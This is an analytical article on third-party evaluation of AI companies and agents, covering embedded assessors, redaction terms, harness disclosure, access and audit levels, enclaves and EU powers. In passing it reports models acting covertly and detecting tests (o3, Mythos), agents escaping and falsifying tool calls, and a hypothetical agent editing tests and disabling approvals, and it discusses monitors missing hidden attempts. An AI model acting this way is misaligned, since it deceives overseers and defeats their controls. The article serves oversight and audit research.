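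Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how the nonprofit research lab will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar faults. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read their full reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and OpenAI's safety documents, and bring some of their own tools. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

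Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. The company specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer. The work may improve OpenAI's safety while the public learns little from it.

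### What Apollo may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and the chance of detection. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

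The rule restricts OpenAI's reasons for a redaction more than the redaction's effects. Suppose Apollo finds that one part of the training process rewards models for hiding mistakes. The finding is embarrassing, but the details of that process are also confidential, so OpenAI could properly ask Apollo to remove them. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that the supporting evidence is missing. Readers would know that there was a problem, but other researchers could not check whether Apollo had understood it correctly.

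Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only with a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence, such as records showing the gap. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report when Apollo cannot confirm it another way.

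Even so, Apollo's right to discuss the limits it works under is a large change. A contract excerpt that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not have told readers which disclosures were forbidden.

| | METR at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models undermine controls in training, tests and internal use | How well OpenAI's tests detect misaligned behavior |
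| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
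| Other limits on the public report | Some redactions were hard to describe | Employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |

### How independent are the evaluators?

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, on September 18, the Forum had published an open letter that gives a standard for judging these terms. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. It sets five conditions:

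1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write, and no payment should depend on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should have a time limit and should protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
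4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except where sensitive data belongs to customers or other third parties.

Both companies have made progress on the second condition. Transluce's agreement also satisfies much of the first and third. Transluce controls its own text and can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone besides OpenAI's management can check whether a redaction hid something important, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

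The redaction clauses fall short of the third condition. "Other non-public information" covers far more than critical interests, and so did Anthropic's right to redact the assessment METR published in November. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is stricter still. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its supervisors, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not. The Forum's fourth condition is the hardest for an evaluator to secure. No clause obliges a company to invite a critic back, and the terms Transluce lists include nothing about retaliation.

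Critics have objected most to the lack of access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. No assessor can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz considers the four organizations good choices and their investigations valuable, but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

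OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they have a process for turning what they learn informally into an official statement. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

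Her description may be accurate, but what she describes still falls short of the original promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The lack of agreed standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI requires approval for ordinary conversations. An evaluator who must request each document or interview has to know what to ask for. As Von Arx pointed out, employees who can speak freely tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

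### Can an evaluator certify that a model is safe?

More access would still leave some questions open. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor checks a clear claim by an accepted method, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Until better methods exist, Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish the evidence, because nobody can develop standards from private judgments.

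Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is hard to verify by sampling. Suppose its team reads a random sample of 30,000 internal sessions and finds no attempt. The team could then be 95% confident only that attempts occur in fewer than about one in 10,000 sessions. If OpenAI's staff ran 100,000 sessions a day, up to about ten of them could still include an attempt.

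Monitors can search every session, but an evaluator also needs to know how many attempts they miss. If the monitors have flagged 100 real attempts, reading those cases won't show whether they missed ten others or a thousand. She could plant 50 known examples of subversion and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 40, or 80%, the 100 real cases would suggest a total of about 125. This works only if the planted examples are about as easy to detect as the real ones, and attempts by a capable model that is trying to hide could easily be harder to detect. The planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors is valuable because it could help estimate what they miss, but Cotra's argument applies here too, because other researchers would need to see the examples to judge whether the estimate was realistic.

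Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's scheme that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessment that depends on a private conversation or an unreleased checkpoint is hard for anyone else to repeat.

### Do they examine the agents that customers use?

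The announced assessments have only indirect connections to the products that customers use:

| Assessment | Closest connection to a customer's agent |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR may assess incidents and practices as well as models, but its first large assessment concerned Anthropic's research |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of safeguards, informed by how businesses use AI |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Its field is biological risk, which depends on the model and its filters more than on a coding harness |
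| Apollo at OpenAI | Sessions in which OpenAI's own staff use the models |
| METR at OpenAI | Behavior that a model learned in training and might carry into a product |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of tests that OpenAI applies to models it may later release |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults inside a model that a product might inherit |

Findings about training matter to customers because the model's learned behavior carries over into the product. If Apollo showed that training rewards a model for concealing failed steps, researchers studying Codex would have good reason to look for false reports of success. But they would still have to test whether Codex's instructions, permissions and checks reduce the problem or make it worse.

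Internal use is closer to the product but can't substitute for it, because the tools and monitoring may differ. A rate that Apollo measured among OpenAI's staff might be much lower or higher than the rate among the public.

OpenAI's September list of areas for outside assessors at least includes the product. As Constantin reported, the first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company adequately manages an activity's risks. A safety case includes its assumptions and the risks that remain. OpenAI wants outsiders to check these arguments for external deployment as well as for training and internal use, and to check whether its teams kept to the conditions. It also wants tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes in realistic settings.

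An assessment of this kind could answer questions about the harness that current ones don't address. For instance, a safety case for Codex might assume that the sandbox confines the agent. The sandbox does not cover outside tools, so an embedded evaluator could count how many customers had connected them and see how often the assumption failed. OpenAI chose instead to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This was a reasonable priority after the summer's incidents, since those agents had escaped during OpenAI's own work, not from a customer's computer. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but again to study OpenAI's alignment tests.

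Logs of customers' sessions are a harder case. Even the Forum's letter exempts customers' sensitive data, so an evaluator given everything requested in the letter might still be unable to read the sessions in which a product failed. The evaluator could ask for anonymous counts, but neither METR's published work at Anthropic nor the pilots at OpenAI have produced any.

### What people outside the arrangement gain

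METR's work at Anthropic does give academics and journalists useful information. Anthropic's August risk report included a section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data, so an outsider could hardly have made that judgment from public documents. According to NPR, METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's progress alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

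The evaluators' statements about their limits are also useful, because outsiders cannot ask about material they do not know exists. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused a request for certain transcripts, a journalist can ask the company why. If Apollo reports that OpenAI would not attest to something, readers know that a conclusion may be incomplete, and a legislator might decide to question the company under oath.

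Outsiders can't repeat the work because they receive neither the transcripts nor the internal models, and they can't choose the next question. Transluce's agreement partly avoids this problem, though by accident. Its public results must concern released models, so other researchers can try similar tests through the API, as long as OpenAI still offers those models and Transluce can publish its methods. They won't have the full reasoning that Transluce could read, but they could see whether the behavior recurs.

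The evaluators do not present their work as a substitute for wider access. Transluce promises to continue its public research and support efforts to give others access, and in its letter the Forum also asks companies to give independent researchers broader access. A developer whose coding agent ignored an instruction can't ask METR to look up the session, and the six METR staff at Anthropic could not investigate every such complaint even if developers could submit them.

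## What would vendors have to open for outsiders to check their agents?

A developer who wants to find out why her coding agent ignored an instruction mostly needs to know which version of the harness she was running, which model answered, and what had changed since the week before. Vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI could publish most of this at little risk. Other questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, require access to the model's internals, which vendors have better reasons to keep private.

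### Describing the harness

The least demanding proposal asks vendors only for a description. Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a Harness Card, a form covering seven groups of settings. Such a card would have helped readers make sense of several odd results from 2026:

| Group | What the card reports | A result it would help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, sandboxing, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps, how the test starts | Kimi K3's zero in Pi, which sets no time limit on shell commands |
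| Tools | The tool list, how the harness describes and selects tools, error messages, which errors it retries, any tools hidden from the model | Claude's low GAIA score in ReAct, which had no search tool |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval, saved memory, caching | GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Scheduling | The loop and the rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and rolling back | GPT-6 Astra getting past a CAPTCHA after openJiuwen told it to continue |
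| Observability | Logs, trajectory format, checkpoints, whether anyone can examine a failure afterward | Fable 5 scores that Opus 4.8 partly earned |
| Verification | How the harness parses and validates output, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies | A small Qwen model ranking first only when a second copy reviewed its actions |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and forbidden actions, limits on side effects, handling of passwords, points where a person must approve | Two Claude Code users having different safeguards |

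A card describes what the vendor thinks the harness does. An honest card for Claude Code in late March 2026 would have left out the bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) ask for records of each run as well as each release. The vendor would record what it shipped and which parts may change. During each run, the harness would record its starting configuration, every important change, its final configuration and the outcome. An agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete work, give a new tool permission to write files, and then switch off the approval step for that tool. Each change may look minor in the log, but together they remove most of the controls on the agent.

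Gertler and colleagues filled in an example for Claude Code from public documentation. They could describe the release, but Claude Code did not produce any of the three records for individual runs. Its session logs and permission events allow only a partial reconstruction. Gertler and colleagues warn that an agent able to disable an approval could leave the change out of a log that it controls. The harness should write the record where the agent can't alter it, and someone should compare the record with what actually happened, because METR found falsified tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts.

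### Locked or factorial comparisons

Zhang and colleagues accept either a locked-harness or a factorial protocol for comparing models. Their own factorial experiment shows what a tester gets for the money. These are the costs and the scores on its 100 programming tasks, averaged over two runs:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
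| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Cost for all three models | $71 | $67 | $78 |

Testing in only one of these harnesses would have cost about a third of the $216 total, but a different model ranks first in each. Kimi's half-point lead in the improved harness is close to a tie, but GLM's rise from near the bottom to the top is harder to dismiss. Rankings on measures other than pass rate can also change with the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one model coped best with reworded tasks in mini-SWE-agent and another did in OpenCode.

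The smallest factorial design that Zhang and colleagues consider valid has two models and two harnesses. With three runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4, this design takes as many runs as testing one model in four harnesses, so it would also cost roughly $3,500 to $15,100 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Locking both models to one harness would halve the cost. That is sensible for a leaderboard that ranks many models, as long as it names the harness and doesn't attribute the ranking to the models alone.

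Testers can run a factorial comparison without the vendors' help. Yao and colleagues gave every pairing of model and harness the same tasks and files, let each harness keep its own prompts and tools, and scored only the finished work. Because this method tests each harness as a whole, it can show that Claude Code suits a model but not which part of Claude Code is responsible. To find that out, a researcher has to change one part at a time, which is easy in Codex's public code but possible in Claude Code only where Anthropic offers a setting.

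Disclosure also doesn't stop a vendor from trying twenty harnesses and publishing an accurate card for the one with the best results. Zhang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Naming the harness before the test would prevent most of this, as would letting an independent tester choose it.

### Versions, change logs and records

Users need a few further records, and vendors already supply parts of each:

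| Record | What vendors provide | What outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Anthropic numbers Claude Code's releases, Codex's public code lets users rebuild earlier harnesses, and Google dates the versions of its hosted agent | Google shut off the hosted agent's May version, and Grok Build's public code began without any history |
| Change log | Codex's public code shows edits to the harness, and Anthropic explained its three spring faults after repairing them | Prompt notice of changes on the server, staged releases and experiments |
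| Which model answered | Anthropic's API names the model behind each response, and Claude Code logs switches | Notice when the model behind a name changes |
| Exportable trajectories | Claude Code saves sessions as plain text, and both Claude Code and Codex export logs | Full reasoning and instructions added on the server; for hosted agents, anything the vendor's interface doesn't return |

The easiest improvement would be a change log, which could be useful without revealing any of a secret prompt. If Anthropic had posted "system prompt changed for all users" with a time on April 16, a tester could have separated results from before and after the change. Offering fixed versions takes more work, because the vendor must keep old software running, sometimes with known security flaws. Keeping each version available for a few months, with notice before it is removed, would be enough for most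 experiments.

### How deep should access go?

Some evaluators need more than any customer could expect. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells her, and how long she has. They then define three levels, partly to give meaning to the EU's phrase "appropriate access":

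| | AL1 | AL2, in addition | AL3, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, a version without training to refuse, full reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, log probabilities, the filters' responses | The network's internal states and training signals, direct access to the filters |
| The agent's set-up | System prompt, permissions, tools | Configuration of connected tools and data, settings such as randomness | Design of the harness |
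| Other information | Topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is often called black-box access because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. AL2 is called grey-box and AL3 white-box. Access, information and time depend on each other. An evaluator with one week can't make use of a thousand pages of documents, but access to log probabilities lets her reach a firm result with fewer samples. Documentation can't replace access if the model has a backdoor that shows only in its internal states.

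The harness fits poorly into this scheme. Charnock and colleagues reserve its design for AL3, alongside a company's most sensitive material, although OpenAI and SpaceXAI publish theirs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but moves even the system prompt up to AL2. Withholding the harness and system prompt could badly mislead an evaluator. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI found in one preliminary test that its production harness and system prompt could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task than its research set-up did. An evaluator who had the model but not the harness could have been wrong about the product by a similar factor.

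None of the levels includes logs of customers' use, so a vendor could grant everything in AL3 and still not tell an evaluator how often its agent fails in use. The omission is understandable, since Charnock and colleagues had in mind tests of dangerous abilities, mostly before release, when a product has no customers.

### The case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that ordinary tests are becoming less useful because models detect them. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages about possibly being tested raised the model's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers can't run this experiment because it requires editing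 the model's reasoning.

Even a model's full written reasoning may not reveal that it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, although the model had written this down in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore asks for access to those states and to any tool a company uses to suppress a model's suspicion during its own tests. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

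This parity rule is attractive because nobody has to update a list of techniques every few months, but it does little where a company's own tests are shallow. Apollo is also an outside evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends, though the o3 result is good evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects a test. Records of ordinary use are a partial alternative because customers' sessions are real, but they can't help with a model that has no customers yet.

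In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more access always helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, varying how many of the model's layers a probe could access (ℓ), how many queries it could make (n) and how many parameters it had (p). For each package r = (ℓ, n, p), they recorded P(r), the best audit quality any probe achieved. If P(r₁) = P(r₂), an auditor could swap one package for the other without losing audit quality.

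How much access to internals helped depended on the task. More queries and larger probes helped more than such access in estimating how unequally a classifier treated two groups of people. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The first step of access to the hidden layers helped a great deal in catching lies by four open language models, and deeper access added little. For kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data, deeper access sometimes didn't help at all.

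So a vendor that refuses access to internals could reasonably offer more queries instead to an evaluator measuring a rate, but not to one looking for concealment. Goyal and colleagues didn't test agents working in a harness, and by "compute" they mean the size of a probe, not an evaluator's computing bill. Their results are a reason to run similar experiments on agents, but they can't yet tell negotiators how much of one kind of access should replace another. In the task about swapped answers, a dishonest developer might also falsify the internal data, unless the auditor's own software collects it.

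### How much can an audit promise?

An access level describes what an evaluator receives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels to describe how far readers can rely on the conclusion:

| Level | Length | Example of a conclusion | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API tests gave no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice may differ from the company's documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
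| AAL-2 | Months | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, deliberate fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware records confirm that the company kept an agreed restriction, even if it tried to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

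Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and in January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is especially useful for agents because AAL-2 auditors check that the system they tested is the one customers receive.

They also warn of "configuration drift", where an audit is correct about one configuration but can mislead about the product a week later because a prompt, a filter or the choice of model has changed. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under a strict version of that rule, a certificate issued for Claude Code in the spring of 2026 would have expired within weeks. An auditor would do better to certify narrow claims and list the changes that would void each one. For example, a new instruction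 to write briefly needn't void a claim that the sandbox blocks network access.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, can protect both the vendor's model and the evaluator's test questions, which neither side wants to hand over. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems that were not in production.

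Suppose UK AISI wants to know how often a vendor's agent leaks a password when a document tells it to. A test in an enclave could run as follows:

1. The institute writes 500 tasks and encrypts them. The vendor encrypts its model and harness.
2. The two sides agree on a short program that will run the tasks, count the leaks and release only the total. Each side reads the program.
3. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program loaded into the enclave. Each side checks that it is the agreed one and only then sends its decryption key.
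4. The program runs the agent against simulated websites and email accounts, because a live internet connection could carry secrets out.
5. The program reports 12 leaks in 500 runs, or 2.4%, and erases everything else.

The institute now has a result from tasks the vendor has never seen, and the vendor has kept its model and harness private. But the institute sees only a total, so it can't tell whether the program counted correctly in unusual cases or why the agent leaked the passwords. It would learn much more if the agreement also let the institute see the 12 failed trajectories, with the system prompt removed. The enclave also doesn't show that the vendor supplied the version its customers use. To show that, the production servers would also have to issue signed statements containing a software fingerprint that matches the tested version's.

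Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. A monitored laptop or a room at the vendor's office is available now and protects the vendor's secrets well, but it protects the evaluator's test much less because the vendor may be able to watch.

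### What access costs the vendor

The worst leak would be of the model itself. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a Google-supported report for the British defense institute RUSI, Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate the risk of theft as high for access to a model's internals and medium for ordinary queries, since a rival can train a copy on the answers. They see no theft risk worth rating for access to tools and the harness, where their main worry is that someone could hide a backdoor in a connected tool and keep access after the project ends.

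These ratings are expert judgments, but they suggest that some kinds of access are easier to make safe than others. Evaluators can study internal states through an interface while the weights stay on the vendor's servers, so vendors can avoid a repeat of Meta's leak. Log probabilities are harder to make safe because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's architecture. For the harness, RUSI's ordinary precautions (accounts that expire automatically, minimal permissions and a checklist for closing access) address most of the risk it identifies.

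Misuse is a greater danger with models that lack safeguards, because an evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, could use one for an attack. RUSI recommends vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and reviewing their queries for suspicious patterns. Those logs would also show the vendor the test questions, which Brundage and colleagues want to keep from it. A third party, such as a government institute, could satisfy both aims by holding the logs and opening them only after an alarm.

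RUSI's risk categories cover theft of the model but not copying of the harness, which worries a company like Anthropic that keeps its harness closed. The concern is legitimate, since a rival could learn a good compaction method from a detailed description. Gertler and colleagues answer that a public card need not include source code or private prompts. The vendor could publish a fingerprint of each file and show the file itself only to authorized checkers. Software suppliers already do something similar when they list a program's components without publishing all its code. The value of the secret is also doubtful, because experiments have mostly found no consistent advantage for vendors' own harnesses.

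Evaluations also take staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check a draft for confidential material, and the people who know an unreleased model best are often busy preparing its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person. Both would help, but evaluators would still need an engineer who can explain strange results. Written records of versions and settings would reduce the number of questions staff have to answer.

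A test loses value once the vendor knows it. The vendor might train on the questions or, without meaning to cheat, keep adjusting the harness until the score improves. It could also recognize an evaluator's account and apply stricter filters to it. Enclaves and regularly changed private questions address the training problem. An evaluator can guard against special treatment by repeating part of the test from ordinary accounts, if the vendor's terms allow it.

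### One audit of a hosted agent

Suppose a vendor hosts an agent that organizes customers' files in cloud storage. The vendor claims that the September version deletes a file without the customer's approval in fewer than one in 10,000 of the sessions in which it works on stored files. An auditor would need the following:

| Question | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Can it happen? | A subscription, test accounts with decoy files, exportable trajectories |
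| Does the claim concern a single product? | A fixed version or a dated change log, and the model's name on every response |
| How often do the vendor's logs show it? | The number of sessions, and the number with a deletion but no recorded approval |
| What do the logs miss? | The storage companies' own deletion records, for a random sample of customers who agree |
| Why does it happen? | Failed trajectories from customers who agree, and a copy of the agent to rerun with one thing changed |

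She begins with her own accounts. She would need about 30,000 runs without an unapproved deletion to be 95% confident that the rate on her tasks is below one in 10,000. Those runs would cost about $140,000 at $4.66 each, and her decoy files might still not resemble what customers store.

The vendor's logs cover far more, with 10 million sessions in September and an unapproved deletion in 400 of them, or one in 25,000. That rate would easily satisfy the claim, but the harness logs a deletion only when the agent uses the deletion tool. An agent can also write a script that deletes files, and the log then shows only that it ran a script. The storage companies record every deletion, so the auditor compares their records with the vendor's approvals. Her program makes the comparison and returns only counts, without anyone reading a customer's files.

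In a random sample of 30,000 sessions, she finds two unapproved deletions that the vendor's log missed. Scaled up to 10 million sessions, that is about 667 more, for a total of 1,067, slightly above the 1,000 that the claim allows. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 480 to 2,800, so the claim could be true or badly wrong. She extends the sample to 300,000 sessions and finds five missed deletions in all. The estimated total falls to 567, with an interval of about 450 to 790, all within the limit.

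This audit didn't require the model's weights, its internal states or an unreleased version. It needs less access to the model than AL1 provides, but it depends on product records that even AL3 leaves out. The main burdens on the vendor are staff time and a careful process for obtaining consent.

Several things remain unverified. Customers who refused may use the agent differently from those who agreed. The vendor could have left troublesome sessions out of its list, and the auditor can check the list against the storage companies' records only for customers who agreed. She also doesn't know whether customers read what they approved. The result covers only the September version, though she could extend it to October if the change log showed no changes to the model, the instructions, the approval step or the deletion tools.

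## What access can governments require?

An audit like that of the hosted agent needs the vendor's cooperation, and a vendor that expects a bad result can decline unless a government requires it to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and let it test their models, and to fine those that refuse. The U.S. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the main state laws mostly require companies to report on themselves.

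| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access | To what | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and models, possibly including weights and source code | No guaranteed publication of evaluations |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators chosen by the company | Models, to an "appropriate" depth | No general right to the results |
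| California's frontier AI law | In force | The state's emergency services office | Incident reports, summaries of some risk assessments | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | A new state office | Incident reports and other disclosures | The company's safety framework |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | The agency | Documents and testimony | Usually little unless it brings or settles a case |
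| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | A new federal regulator | Models it evaluates | Depends on the final text |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Research results, free of charge |

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for the documents that the AI Act already requires, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. A company that gives no answer, or an incomplete or misleading one, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

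Testing a model needs more justification. *Article 92*, as the European Commission publishes it, allows a test when the Office cannot judge compliance from the documents or is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one on the scale of the whole EU. The Commission can then request access through the API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to a model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's employees can reach, which is more than OpenAI has given Transluce. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer doesn't learn the test questions. Each request must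 fit the purpose of the evaluation, and a formal decision must specify the means of access and the deadline.

In urgent cases, the regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market temporarily if there is initial evidence of a breach. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office has no such power, which contradicts the regulation. He also doubted that a restriction would matter if people could still reach the model online, and that objection is harder to answer.

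Outsiders may learn little from an evaluation, because the regulation has detailed rules protecting business secrets but does not require the Commission to publish what its testers find. A researcher studying Codex could read that OpenAI had paid a fine without being able to see the tests that led to it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to test a model. The closest substitute is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

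Signatories to the Code must get qualified independent evaluators to assess their most powerful models, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a suitable evaluator and failed. Evaluators may receive the model's internal states, its reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. But the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so two companies could provide very different access and both say they had complied. Charnock and colleagues intended their three levels to fill this gap.

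For models already on the market, the Code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing in good faith. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators the company has accepted, not everyone with an account.

### Does a duty on the model reach the harness?

The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, and an agent falls under both. The European Commission's preliminary view, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it usually has an interface. *Article 75*, in the Commission's amended text, makes the AI Office the only supervisor, with a few exceptions, when the same company provides both the model and the system.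 That appears to cover Claude Code and Codex. If someone else sold a harness that used Claude, a national authority would normally supervise it.

Having one supervisor for model and harness should help, because the Office could decide whether it had authority without first working out which part was at fault. But the Act sets few duties for an ordinary coding agent, which must not manipulate people in prohibited ways and must meet certain transparency rules. Stricter requirements, including automatic event logs, will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that repairs software usually would not.

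Article 92 lets the Commission test the model, but neither it nor the implementing regulation mentions a harness or customers' logs. There is still a good argument that the Commission can demand the harness. Under the Code, companies should evaluate a model with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use. To check whether Anthropic had done this for Claude, the AI Office would need to know what Claude Code adds. A hosted agent's harness may also run on the servers the Commission can inspect. No court has ruled on this yet.

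Logs are harder for governments to obtain. Suppose the AI Office wanted to know how often a hosted agent deletes files without approval. It could request the number of sessions and unapproved deletions if it needed them to assess compliance with a particular duty. If the agent were evading human control, the figures would be relevant to a systemic risk, and the AI Office could easily justify the request. If a bug in the harness were deleting users' photos, the link to systemic risk would be much weaker, even though customers might care more about the bug.

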